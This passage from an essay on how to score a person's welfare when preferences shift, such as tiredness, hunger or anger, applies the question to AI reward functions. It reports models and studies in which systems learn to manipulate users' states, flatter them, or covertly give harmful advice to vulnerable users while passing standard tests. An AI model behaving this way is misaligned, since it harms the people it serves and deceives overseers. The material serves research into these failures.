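Part of Pettigrew's argument is that simpler rules go wrong. One such rule is to follow only present preferences. Omar would then follow his plan if he were choosing in the morning and abandon it if he were choosing in the evening, and neither decision would take into account that his preferences conflict.

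Another simple rule is to score each moment by what the person values at that moment. Pettigrew objects with the case of Chinara, who is considering writing a novel. While she is writing, she will care a lot about having written a novel, but she won't value the writing itself. Once she has finished, she will no longer care about having written it. She never gets something she values at the time, so the rule implies that she shouldn't write the book. Pettigrew thinks it must at least be reasonable for her to write it. People who train for years for one race may be in a similar position.

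A third possibility is to follow higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. On the sofa, Omar may wish he were the kind of person who felt like running. But Pettigrew sees no general reason to give this wish priority. Omar could resolve the conflict either by learning to like running or by giving up the wish to be a runner. Higher-order preferences can also change, and then we would again have to decide which state's judgement should count.

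Strohmaier and Messerli explain that Pettigrew bases the weights in the average on how closely the selves are connected. A past self has a claim to some weight if the person now benefits from its sacrifices. For example, Omar may have skipped his lunch break so that he could leave work in time to run. Selves also count for more if they share memories, beliefs and values with the present one.

This works better for the choices Pettigrew mainly has in mind, such as whether to become a parent or join the police, than for tiredness. Omar at breakfast and Omar at six share almost all of their memories and beliefs, so these connections hardly help to set the weights. It also isn't clear that his values have changed. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person wants lemon sorbet on Monday and dark chocolate ice cream on Friday, but values the pleasure of eating throughout. If Omar values comfort and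 fitness equally all day, and tiredness only changes how much comfort the sofa gives him, there are no conflicting values to average.

The average can also include mistakes. The next day, Omar may give the missed run a value of 7 partly because he has forgotten how tired he was.

Even sincere later approval can be a poor guide. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who is deciding when to become pregnant. If she conceives now, a virus she is carrying will give her child a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. But she would probably love a child conceived now so much that she wouldn't swap them for any other. She would predictably be glad of her choice, but that seems a bad reason not to wait. Omar's friends may be right that he will be glad if he goes, but they also need to show that his gladness would be a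 response to something good about the run.

Pettigrew can reply that the weights are supposed to be a matter of judgement. He thinks rationality puts few strict limits on them, so people can reasonably differ over how much to defer to their past or future selves. That is sensible for someone deciding about their own life. But a modeller who wants a number for Omar's welfare has to choose the weights for him, and with these figures, changing one of them by 0.1 reverses the answer.

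### No inner judge

According to Thoma, the economist Robert Sugden argues in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage* that it is a mistake to search for a person's real preference. Many economists explain inconsistent choices by supposing that people have consistent underlying preferences that psychological biases distort. Sugden objects that this requires an "inner rational agent" trapped in a "psychological shell", and that psychology gives us no reason to believe in one.

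Sugden explains the effect of context on choice by attention. Shoppers are more likely to buy food displayed at eye level, and hunger affects which snack people order for the following week. In both cases, the context draws attention to some features of the options and away from others. The same process explains what people choose in every context, so there is no need to assume a hidden agent who chooses correctly in one of them. He argues that even a perfectly rational person, whom he calls SuperReasoner, would have the feelings that direct attention, and so might also choose differently in different contexts.

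Sugden applied this argument to Joe in work with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux. As DesRoches reports, they suppose Joe cares about both his health and life's small pleasures, and thinks there is a time to be resolute and a time to be spontaneous. He gives more weight to pleasure when he is in front of the cake and to his waistline when he is in front of the mirror. Hausman would have to show that Joe makes an error of reasoning in the cafeteria, and merely preferring the cake isn't one.

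Sugden's own proposal is to rank sets of options instead of individual options. People are better off when they gain an option without losing any. This doesn't settle whether Omar should run, but it implies that he is better off with a park that stays open in the evening than with one that closes at five, whatever he decides.

One difficulty is that an extra option can make someone worse off, as it might for the person who would be happier with no sweets in the house. Another is that it's unclear how to judge a contract that fines Omar for every run he misses. The offer gives him an extra option in the morning, but signing it means he can no longer stay in for free. Sugden could reply that he is looking for rules that citizens can accept as being in their interests, not trying to measure how well any evening goes. That aim is reasonable, but it means his criterion can't supply the numbers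 for a reward function.

Thoma accepts much of Sugden's criticism but doesn't think it requires giving up on ranking options. In her view, the desires that matter are more basic ones about the features of options, such as Omar's desires to be fit and to be comfortable. He forms an overall preference from these desires when he has to choose. If he always chooses the same way, this suggests his desires are clear enough to favour one option. If he chooses differently when he is tired, and hasn't made a factual mistake, his desires may not be precise enough to determine which option is better. This gives Bernheim and Rangel's framework a rationale that doesn't involve an inner agent.

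She acknowledges one remaining worry, that the approach lets others override people's choices about how to achieve their own ends. She asks why, if we let people follow their own views about what is ultimately good for them even when those views are wrong, we shouldn't also let them make mistakes about how to get it.

DesRoches defends a more limited kind of true preference. He argues that some people have a lasting commitment to a value such as health, which they endorse on reflection and see as a source of reasons. In his example, Joe can choose a plan that fits this commitment and stick to it. Joe could also get himself to choose the fruit by drinking a litre of water before entering the cafeteria, which would reduce his craving. But that would be uncomfortable, so he does better if he can just stick to his plan.

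If Omar has a commitment to health, it is a reason to go for the run. But the commitment requires a healthy pattern over time, and someone who runs three times a week can miss a Tuesday without breaking it. Omar therefore has a good reason not to skip every run, but the commitment doesn't settle whether he is too tired for this one.

### Is there a true reward function?

AI researchers face the same dispute when they ask whether a person has a "true reward function" for an AI system to learn. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a function would require a single correct way to score a person's whole history, including every change in how the person evaluates things, and they doubt that one exists. A fixed reward function could mathematically reproduce any such score, but Harsanyi, Kahneman and Pettigrew would each give a different answer about which score is correct, and Bernheim would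 leave some of the options unranked. Carroll and colleagues also mention that a person might have a separate true reward function for each cognitive state, with no way to reduce them to one.

A true function could exist if some things were objectively worth more than others and people's changing values were estimates of that worth. Pettigrew considers and rejects this view. Suppose the run is really worth either 8 or 0. When Omar is rested, he thinks there is a 75% chance it is worth 8, so he values it at 6. When he is tired, he thinks the chance is only 12.5%, so he values it at 1. His two judgements would then be conflicting estimates of the same fact, and we could ask which was based on better evidence. But most tired people don't seem to change their estimates this way. Omar may be just as sure as he was at breakfast that running is worthwhile, and still not want to go.

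Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic about AI assistants, because people often help each other acceptably well without such a theory. Omar's friends can ask him whether he is just a bit tired or really worn out, and in many cases his answer will be enough.

### Reasons, information and pressure

That question is useful because tiredness can affect Omar's judgement in different ways. It can give him a reason to stay in, since the run will feel worse and rest will do him more good than if he weren't tired. It can give him information. At breakfast he could only guess how he would feel, but by six he knows, and he may also have noticed that his knee is sore. Or it can just put pressure on him, making the sofa harder to leave without making the run any less worthwhile.

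Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can separate these effects. Harsanyi's ideal judge would consider the reasons and the information and ignore the pressure. Kahneman's measure would count how the tiredness feels, regardless of how strongly it influences Omar's choice. Bernheim would discard a judgement that rests on bad information, but has no general way to distinguish reasons from pressure. Pettigrew's average would include the pressure along with everything else in Omar's judgement at six. Sugden would question whether anyone is entitled to call it pressure if there is no inner Omar for it to act on.

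Sugden's challenge is hardest to answer when the context doesn't change the options themselves, as when a shop moves a cake to eye level. Tiredness is easier to investigate because it changes what the run is like. If Omar goes out on several tired evenings and stops minding after ten minutes each time, most of his reluctance was probably pressure. If he rates the whole run as miserable, he had a good reason to stay in. These runs can show that one of his judgements was wrong about the misery, but they don't settle how much the misery should count against his fitness.

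Between breakfast and six o'clock, the value Omar puts on the run falls from 6 to 1. Suppose 2 points of this fall come from how much worse the run will feel than he expected, 1 point from his sore knee, and 2 points from pressure. The run is then really worth 3. The value he puts on the sofa rises from 2 to 5. If 2 points of that rise are real relief, the sofa is worth 4, so he is right to stay in, though by a smaller margin than he thinks. If his knee were fine and the run would feel only 1 point worse than he expected, the run would be worth 5, and he should go.

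## What a system does when it maximises each version

If Omar's friends misjudge one evening, he can tell them the next day. An AI system that acts on a reward function can repeat the same mistake every evening, and can also change the person whose welfare it is meant to improve.

When a system maximises a reward function, k, the unpleasantness of hunger itself, matters much more than it did for predicting Ana's choice between lunch and work. Suppose an AI assistant can stimulate her appetite every hour and then feed her. If the reward function counts the higher value of a meal eaten while hungry but omits the unpleasantness of hunger, an hour of eating while hungry scores 8 and an hour of work on a full stomach scores 5. The assistant then gets the highest total by making her hungry and feeding her all day. If the function also subtracts a k of 3 for the hunger, both hours score 5, and the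 assistant gains nothing by making her hungry.

### One reward function for each state of mind

A system can also change how people judge what happens to them. Carroll and colleagues model this as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has a separate reward function, R_θ(s, x, s′), for each cognitive state θ. The system's action x affects both the next situation and the person's next cognitive state, so the same event can get a different score after the person changes. The developer's choice of which scores to count determines which changes in the person are worth causing.

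The full scores for Diana and her AI personal trainer are:

| | Left alone | Nudged to exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

She starts out tired. At each next step, she is energised if she was nudged and tired if she was left alone.

If the trainer adds up her judgements from each moment, nudging her at each of H steps gives a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), and leaving her alone gives 10H. Leaving her alone scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but nudging scores higher over three (100 against 30), and the gap grows by 90 with each further step.

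The trainer therefore leaves tired Diana alone if it plans one or two steps ahead, but nudges her if it plans three. A developer could easily change the number of steps for technical reasons without thinking about Diana's refusal.

A stronger refusal only delays the result. If tired Diana scored a nudge at −1,000, constant nudging would still win when there are thirteen or more steps. Carroll and colleagues consider letting the reluctant self strengthen its objection as the number of steps grows. But the other self could then raise its own scores, and the two would keep escalating forever.

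They also prove that a system that adds up momentary scores will cause an irreversible change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average score per step would be higher after the change than the system could ever make it without the change. Tiredness is reversible, so the theorem doesn't cover Diana's case, but the arithmetic is similar.

### Other judges for the same ten steps

The table shows Diana's totals over ten steps under four scoring rules.

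| Whose judgement scores every step | Always left alone | Always nudged |
|---|---|---|
| Diana's at that moment | 100 | 800 |
| Diana's at the start, when she is tired | 100 | −1,000 |
| Diana's at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Energised Diana's | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Using her judgement at the start protects her refusal, but only because she happened to be tired then. If she had set up the trainer just after a workout, the same rule would favour nudging her every time, even if she later got tired for some other reason, because her present wishes would no longer count. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". It could happen if a developer learned someone's reward function once and then trained a system on it for a long time.

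Scoring by Diana's judgement at the end gives the trainer the most freedom. It doesn't need three steps, since a single nudge scores 100 and leaving her alone scores 10. The nudge scores higher because it turns Diana into someone who approves of it. A trainer that asked for a rating after each workout would be using something close to this rule.

A developer could instead use one self's judgement throughout. The trainer would always nudge if energised Diana were the judge, and never if tired Diana were. This approach is sensible if there is a good independent reason to trust one of them, such as an account of which state's judgement is better informed.

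Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious objective. The system may follow a policy only if every self the person could become scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. For Diana, each nudge lowers tired Diana's total by 110, so the only acceptable policy is to leave her alone.

Energised Diana does object to being left alone, scoring ten steps of it at −1,000. Her objection has no effect because the test compares every policy with doing nothing, so doing nothing always passes. Suppose Diana belonged to a running club that phoned its members every evening, and the developer treated those calls as the baseline. Energised Diana would score any reduction in calls as a loss, so constant nudging would be the only policy to pass. In a conflict like Diana's, the test preserves whatever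 the developer treats as normal. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline can be hard to define and think developers should be especially careful when it is.

### The same numbers for Bob

Bob uses an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. Before that, he would want the system never to show him any, even if he came to believe them. Carroll and colleagues give Bob the same numbers as Diana, with "show conspiracy theories" in place of "nudge".

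Many people would trust energised Diana over tired Diana, and Bob before his conversion over Bob after it. But a system whose rule uses only the numbers can't do both, because it can't nudge Diana off the couch without also converting Bob.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this argument depends partly on what their model leaves out. We can test how much by adding some facts.

Suppose Diana is tired because she is coming down with flu. Her scores this evening could be the same, since exercise might briefly make her feel better, but she then spends three days in bed. If the model includes those days and she scores them badly enough, leaving her alone gets the higher total. The missing fact here was a later consequence, so the ordinary sum handles it once the model covers enough time. The same is true of clickbait, another of their examples, which scores well if a system counts only the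 next click but loses over a longer period because users become disillusioned with the recommendations.

Extending the model by a year might not help in Bob's case, because his conversion may never make him feel worse. The model would need to account for the fact that the theories he adopts are false. Carroll and colleagues mention the possibility of scoring events as the person would score them with correct beliefs. That would remove the converted Bob's approval, but energised Diana could keep hers, because it needn't depend on any false belief.

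So the cases of Diana and Bob match partly because both are described in so little detail. But adding facts didn't remove the need for judgement. Someone had to decide that false beliefs disqualify Bob's approval, and a strict hedonist might disagree if Bob was happier after his conversion. Correct beliefs don't settle Diana's case either, because she may know all the facts about exercise and still want to stay on the couch.

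Carroll and colleagues reply that nobody could list every relevant fact for a system as open-ended as a social media feed. They add that Bob's 100 and Diana's 100 may not be on a common scale, so the numbers could match even if each set was correct for the person it described. The first point is practical, and a developer working on a narrow task, such as reminders to exercise, could do much better than their two-line model. The second matters more for a theory of welfare, because we can't infer equal benefits from equal numbers without first showing that the numbers measure the same thing.

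### What the selves leave out

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the system overrides the selves even though they agree with each other. The system can either leave a person alone or put them into a different state.

| | Left alone | System acts |
|---|---|---|
| Original state | 5 | 0 |
| Changed state | 25 | 20 |

In both states, the person scores being left alone 5 points higher than being acted on. But everything scores 20 points higher in the changed state, so a system that maximises the sum of momentary scores will act. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone gives 50. Acting nine times and then stopping gives 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the preference the person holds in both states, and they count the example as a further reason to doubt the momentary sum.

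That seems right if the system is slipping someone a drug that makes everything seem wonderful, but the same numbers could describe cooking dinner. Suppose hunger makes each hour 20 worse, and the effort of cooking makes an hour 5 worse. Whether hungry or sated, the person scores an hour without cooking 5 higher than an hour with it. They should still cook, because the effort makes one hour 5 worse and being fed makes the next hour 20 better.

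A hungry person would say so if asked, because they would look forward to no longer being hungry. The hungry self's reward function can't reflect this because it scores every hour as though the person were still hungry. The benefit of relief therefore cancels out, as k did in Ana's choices. The problem disappears if the model treats hunger as part of the situation instead of as part of θ, because cooking then has the higher total and there is no second reward function that could rank the options differently.

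The same blind spot can let a system make someone feel worse. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is rather implausible, Charlie always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. He wants to drink two units a day, so he drinks one. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original standard, this raises his score from −1 to 0. The anxious Charlie scores the same day at −5, because he has missed his new target and is worried.

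Frightening Charlie is the best policy by his original standard. It also passes the cautious test, which requires every self to accept the policy. The anxious Charlie would have been even more disappointed with one unit of water, and his worry is equally bad whether he drinks one unit or two, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The test is designed to protect people from unwanted influence, but it permits making a man anxious and would forbid the cooking. It gets both cases wrong because it compares actions within each state but never compares the states themselves. A model needs a separate term for how a state feels, and has to include that term when comparing actions that lead to different states.

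### Suppressing hunger instead of feeding someone

Including k also creates a problem, because feeding Ana is only one way to stop her feeling hungry. Suppose the assistant can also give her a pill that makes her feel sated and value food as a sated person would. The hour scores 8 − 3 = 5 if she eats when hungry, and also 5 if she takes the pill and works. The totals are equal over any number of hours, so if the pill is slightly cheaper than lunch, the assistant never feeds her.

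The model wrongly uses one number, a, for both how hungry Ana feels and how much her body needs food. The pill changes only the feeling. If her concentration falls after four hours without food, an hour of work might drop in value from 5 to 3 even though she feels fine. Eight hours on the pill would then score (4 × 5) + (4 × 3) = 32, while eight hours with meals would score 40. A fuller model would also include the damage that days without food do to her health. Felt hunger belongs in k, and the body's need for food belongs in the description of the situation, where it can affect Ana's work and health whether or not she notices it.

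People have long chewed coca leaves to dull hunger and fatigue. For a labourer who can't get enough to eat, the relief is a real benefit, and it would be odd to give it no weight. But the labourer is still malnourished. An aid programme scored by hunger ratings could get the same score whether it handed out leaves or food.

Modern appetite-suppressing drugs are harder to judge. Semaglutide, for example, imitates the gut hormone GLP-1. Doctors prescribe it for obesity, and many people with obesity often feel hungry even though their bodies have plenty of stored energy. Suppressing their hunger doesn't leave a need unmet, unlike suppressing the labourer's. It removes an unpleasant feeling and usually helps them lose weight, though nausea is common and some people end up eating too little.

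The drug may also take away some of the pleasure of eating. Suppose it makes Ana value every hour as she does when sated. The value of an hour of work she would have spent hungry rises from 2 to 5, and the value of a meal she would have eaten hungry falls from 5 to 2. Leaving her health aside, she gains 3 for every hour of hunger away from food and loses 3 for every hour of eating.

| Ana's day without the drug | Gain at work | Loss at meals | Net effect | Effect if only k counts |
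|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry for four hours of work and two of meals | 12 | 6 | +6 | +18 |
| Hungry only for two hours of meals | 0 | 6 | −6 | +6 |

A system that counted only the reduction in felt hunger would recommend the drug in both cases. If it also counted the value of meals, it would conclude, more believably, that someone who is hungry all day has much more to gain than someone who only works up an appetite for dinner. For a patient with serious obesity, the health effects could easily outweigh everything in the table.

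The same distinction applies to distress. A worried person may feel better after reassurance and still have the problem that worried them. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) argues that the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback treats reducing distress and being useful as the same thing. It proposes lowering the reward when the emotional tone of a reply is too similar to that of the user's message. The penalty is 0.1 times the amount by which the similarity exceeds 0.3, so a reply with a similarity of 0.8 loses 0.05.

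These values are a theoretical starting point. The penalty might discourage a chatbot from answering panic with panic, but it measures tone, not whether the reply met a need, so a soothing answer that ignored the user's overdue rent would incur no penalty.

### Training on people's reactions at the time

A system that learns from people's approval can also exploit distorted judgement. If hunger, anger or exhaustion makes people approve of things that aren't good for them, the system can score well by giving them those things, or by reaching them when they are in one of those states. It can do this without causing the state itself. For example, a shop can email special offers at half past five, when many customers are likely to be tired already.

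In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI said sometimes favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem. The model had done well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

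This is good evidence that users' immediate approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about passing states. OpenAI changed several things at once and believes they acted in combination. It also didn't report whether angry or upset users gave more approving ratings than calm ones. Still, people rate a reply after reading it, so if a reply makes someone angrier, the angrier person rates it. This is much like scoring Diana's nudge by her judgement at the end.

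Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to do it. The chatbot gave almost entirely appropriate advice at first, but learned to give such replies within a few rounds of training.

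The model learned to give harmful advice even when only 2% of users rewarded it, and it still treated the other 98% properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the total.

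The vulnerable users in this experiment differed from the rest in character. The researchers described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, not as tired or upset. But the chatbot could also identify them from other clues, so it might learn to use signs of a passing state, such as the time of night or a run of angry messages. Nobody has shown this with real users, and Williams and colleagues point out that such an experiment would raise ethical problems.

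A system that can't tell who is vulnerable may change its behaviour towards everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot to be empathetic, using another language model to play its users. The reward was the emotion score that the simulated user gave at the end of each conversation. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from none to half, then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault.

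As the share of users seeking validation grew, the chatbot told more of the writers who were at fault that they weren't in the wrong. This rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of users seeking validation. When no users sought validation, training barely changed the rate, which stayed at about 35%. The chatbot could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who weren't, but it approved of both groups more often. Asking the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong hardly helped writers at fault. Approval rose by 11 points among those who asked and by 13 points among those who didn't.

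When Zhang and colleagues gave the chatbot each user's goal during training, it approved of at least 96% of the users who wanted approval, including those at fault, and became stricter with users at fault who had other goals. If wanting validation when upset has the same effect, a system that can recognise upset users may give uncritical replies only to them, while the ratings of upset users may make a system that can't recognise them less critical of calm users too. This is an inference, because the users in the experiment were all played by a language model and had hidden goals, not measured moods.

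Finished models treat people differently when told how those people feel. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models similar posts, first as a stranger's story and then as the user's own. Depending on the model, 28% to 46% of the criticisms of the stranger disappeared when the user was the one at fault. Telling the model that the user had been feeling lonely raised this share by a further 13 percentage points on average. Mentioning distress raised it by 10 points, and mentioning joy by 8.

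The effect of joy suggests that pity isn't the whole explanation, since almost any mention of feelings made the models less critical. Li and colleagues didn't study how the models came to behave this way, so the results don't show that training on momentary reactions was the cause. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed by 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed much less unless the user described the feeling directly.

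Holding back criticism is sometimes right. Criticism probably hurts more when someone is already distressed, and that extra hurt matters, so a good friend might wait until the next day. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users said that its validation had supported them through difficult times, while others said that constant validation could lead people to cut off relationships. Comfort does harm when it replaces something the person needs to hear. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve people's well-being, describes conversations in which users were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, and the chatbot kept confirming their delusions when it could have suggested an ordinary explanation.

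Yin and colleagues propose using simulations to train emotionally aware systems to balance a person's immediate feelings against longer-term goals. They would base these simulations on records of people's beliefs, goals, actions and outcomes over time. Such records could show that a reply which calmed someone on Monday left them worse off by Friday. The proposal is a framework, not an experiment, and a developer who adopted it would still have to decide how to weigh immediate relief against later harm.

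A simpler approach would be to ask for a second rating once the state has passed. Suppose a furious user asks a chatbot at eleven at night to help write a resignation letter. A reply that says "send it" may get a thumbs-up that night and a thumbs-down at breakfast, while a reply that suggests waiting may get the opposite. Training on both ratings would at least show the developer that they conflict. But the breakfast rating can also be wrong, because the user may have forgotten by then how bad the job was. And if the chatbot has encouraged the anger all night, the user may still be furious at breakfast and give "send it" a second thumbs-up.
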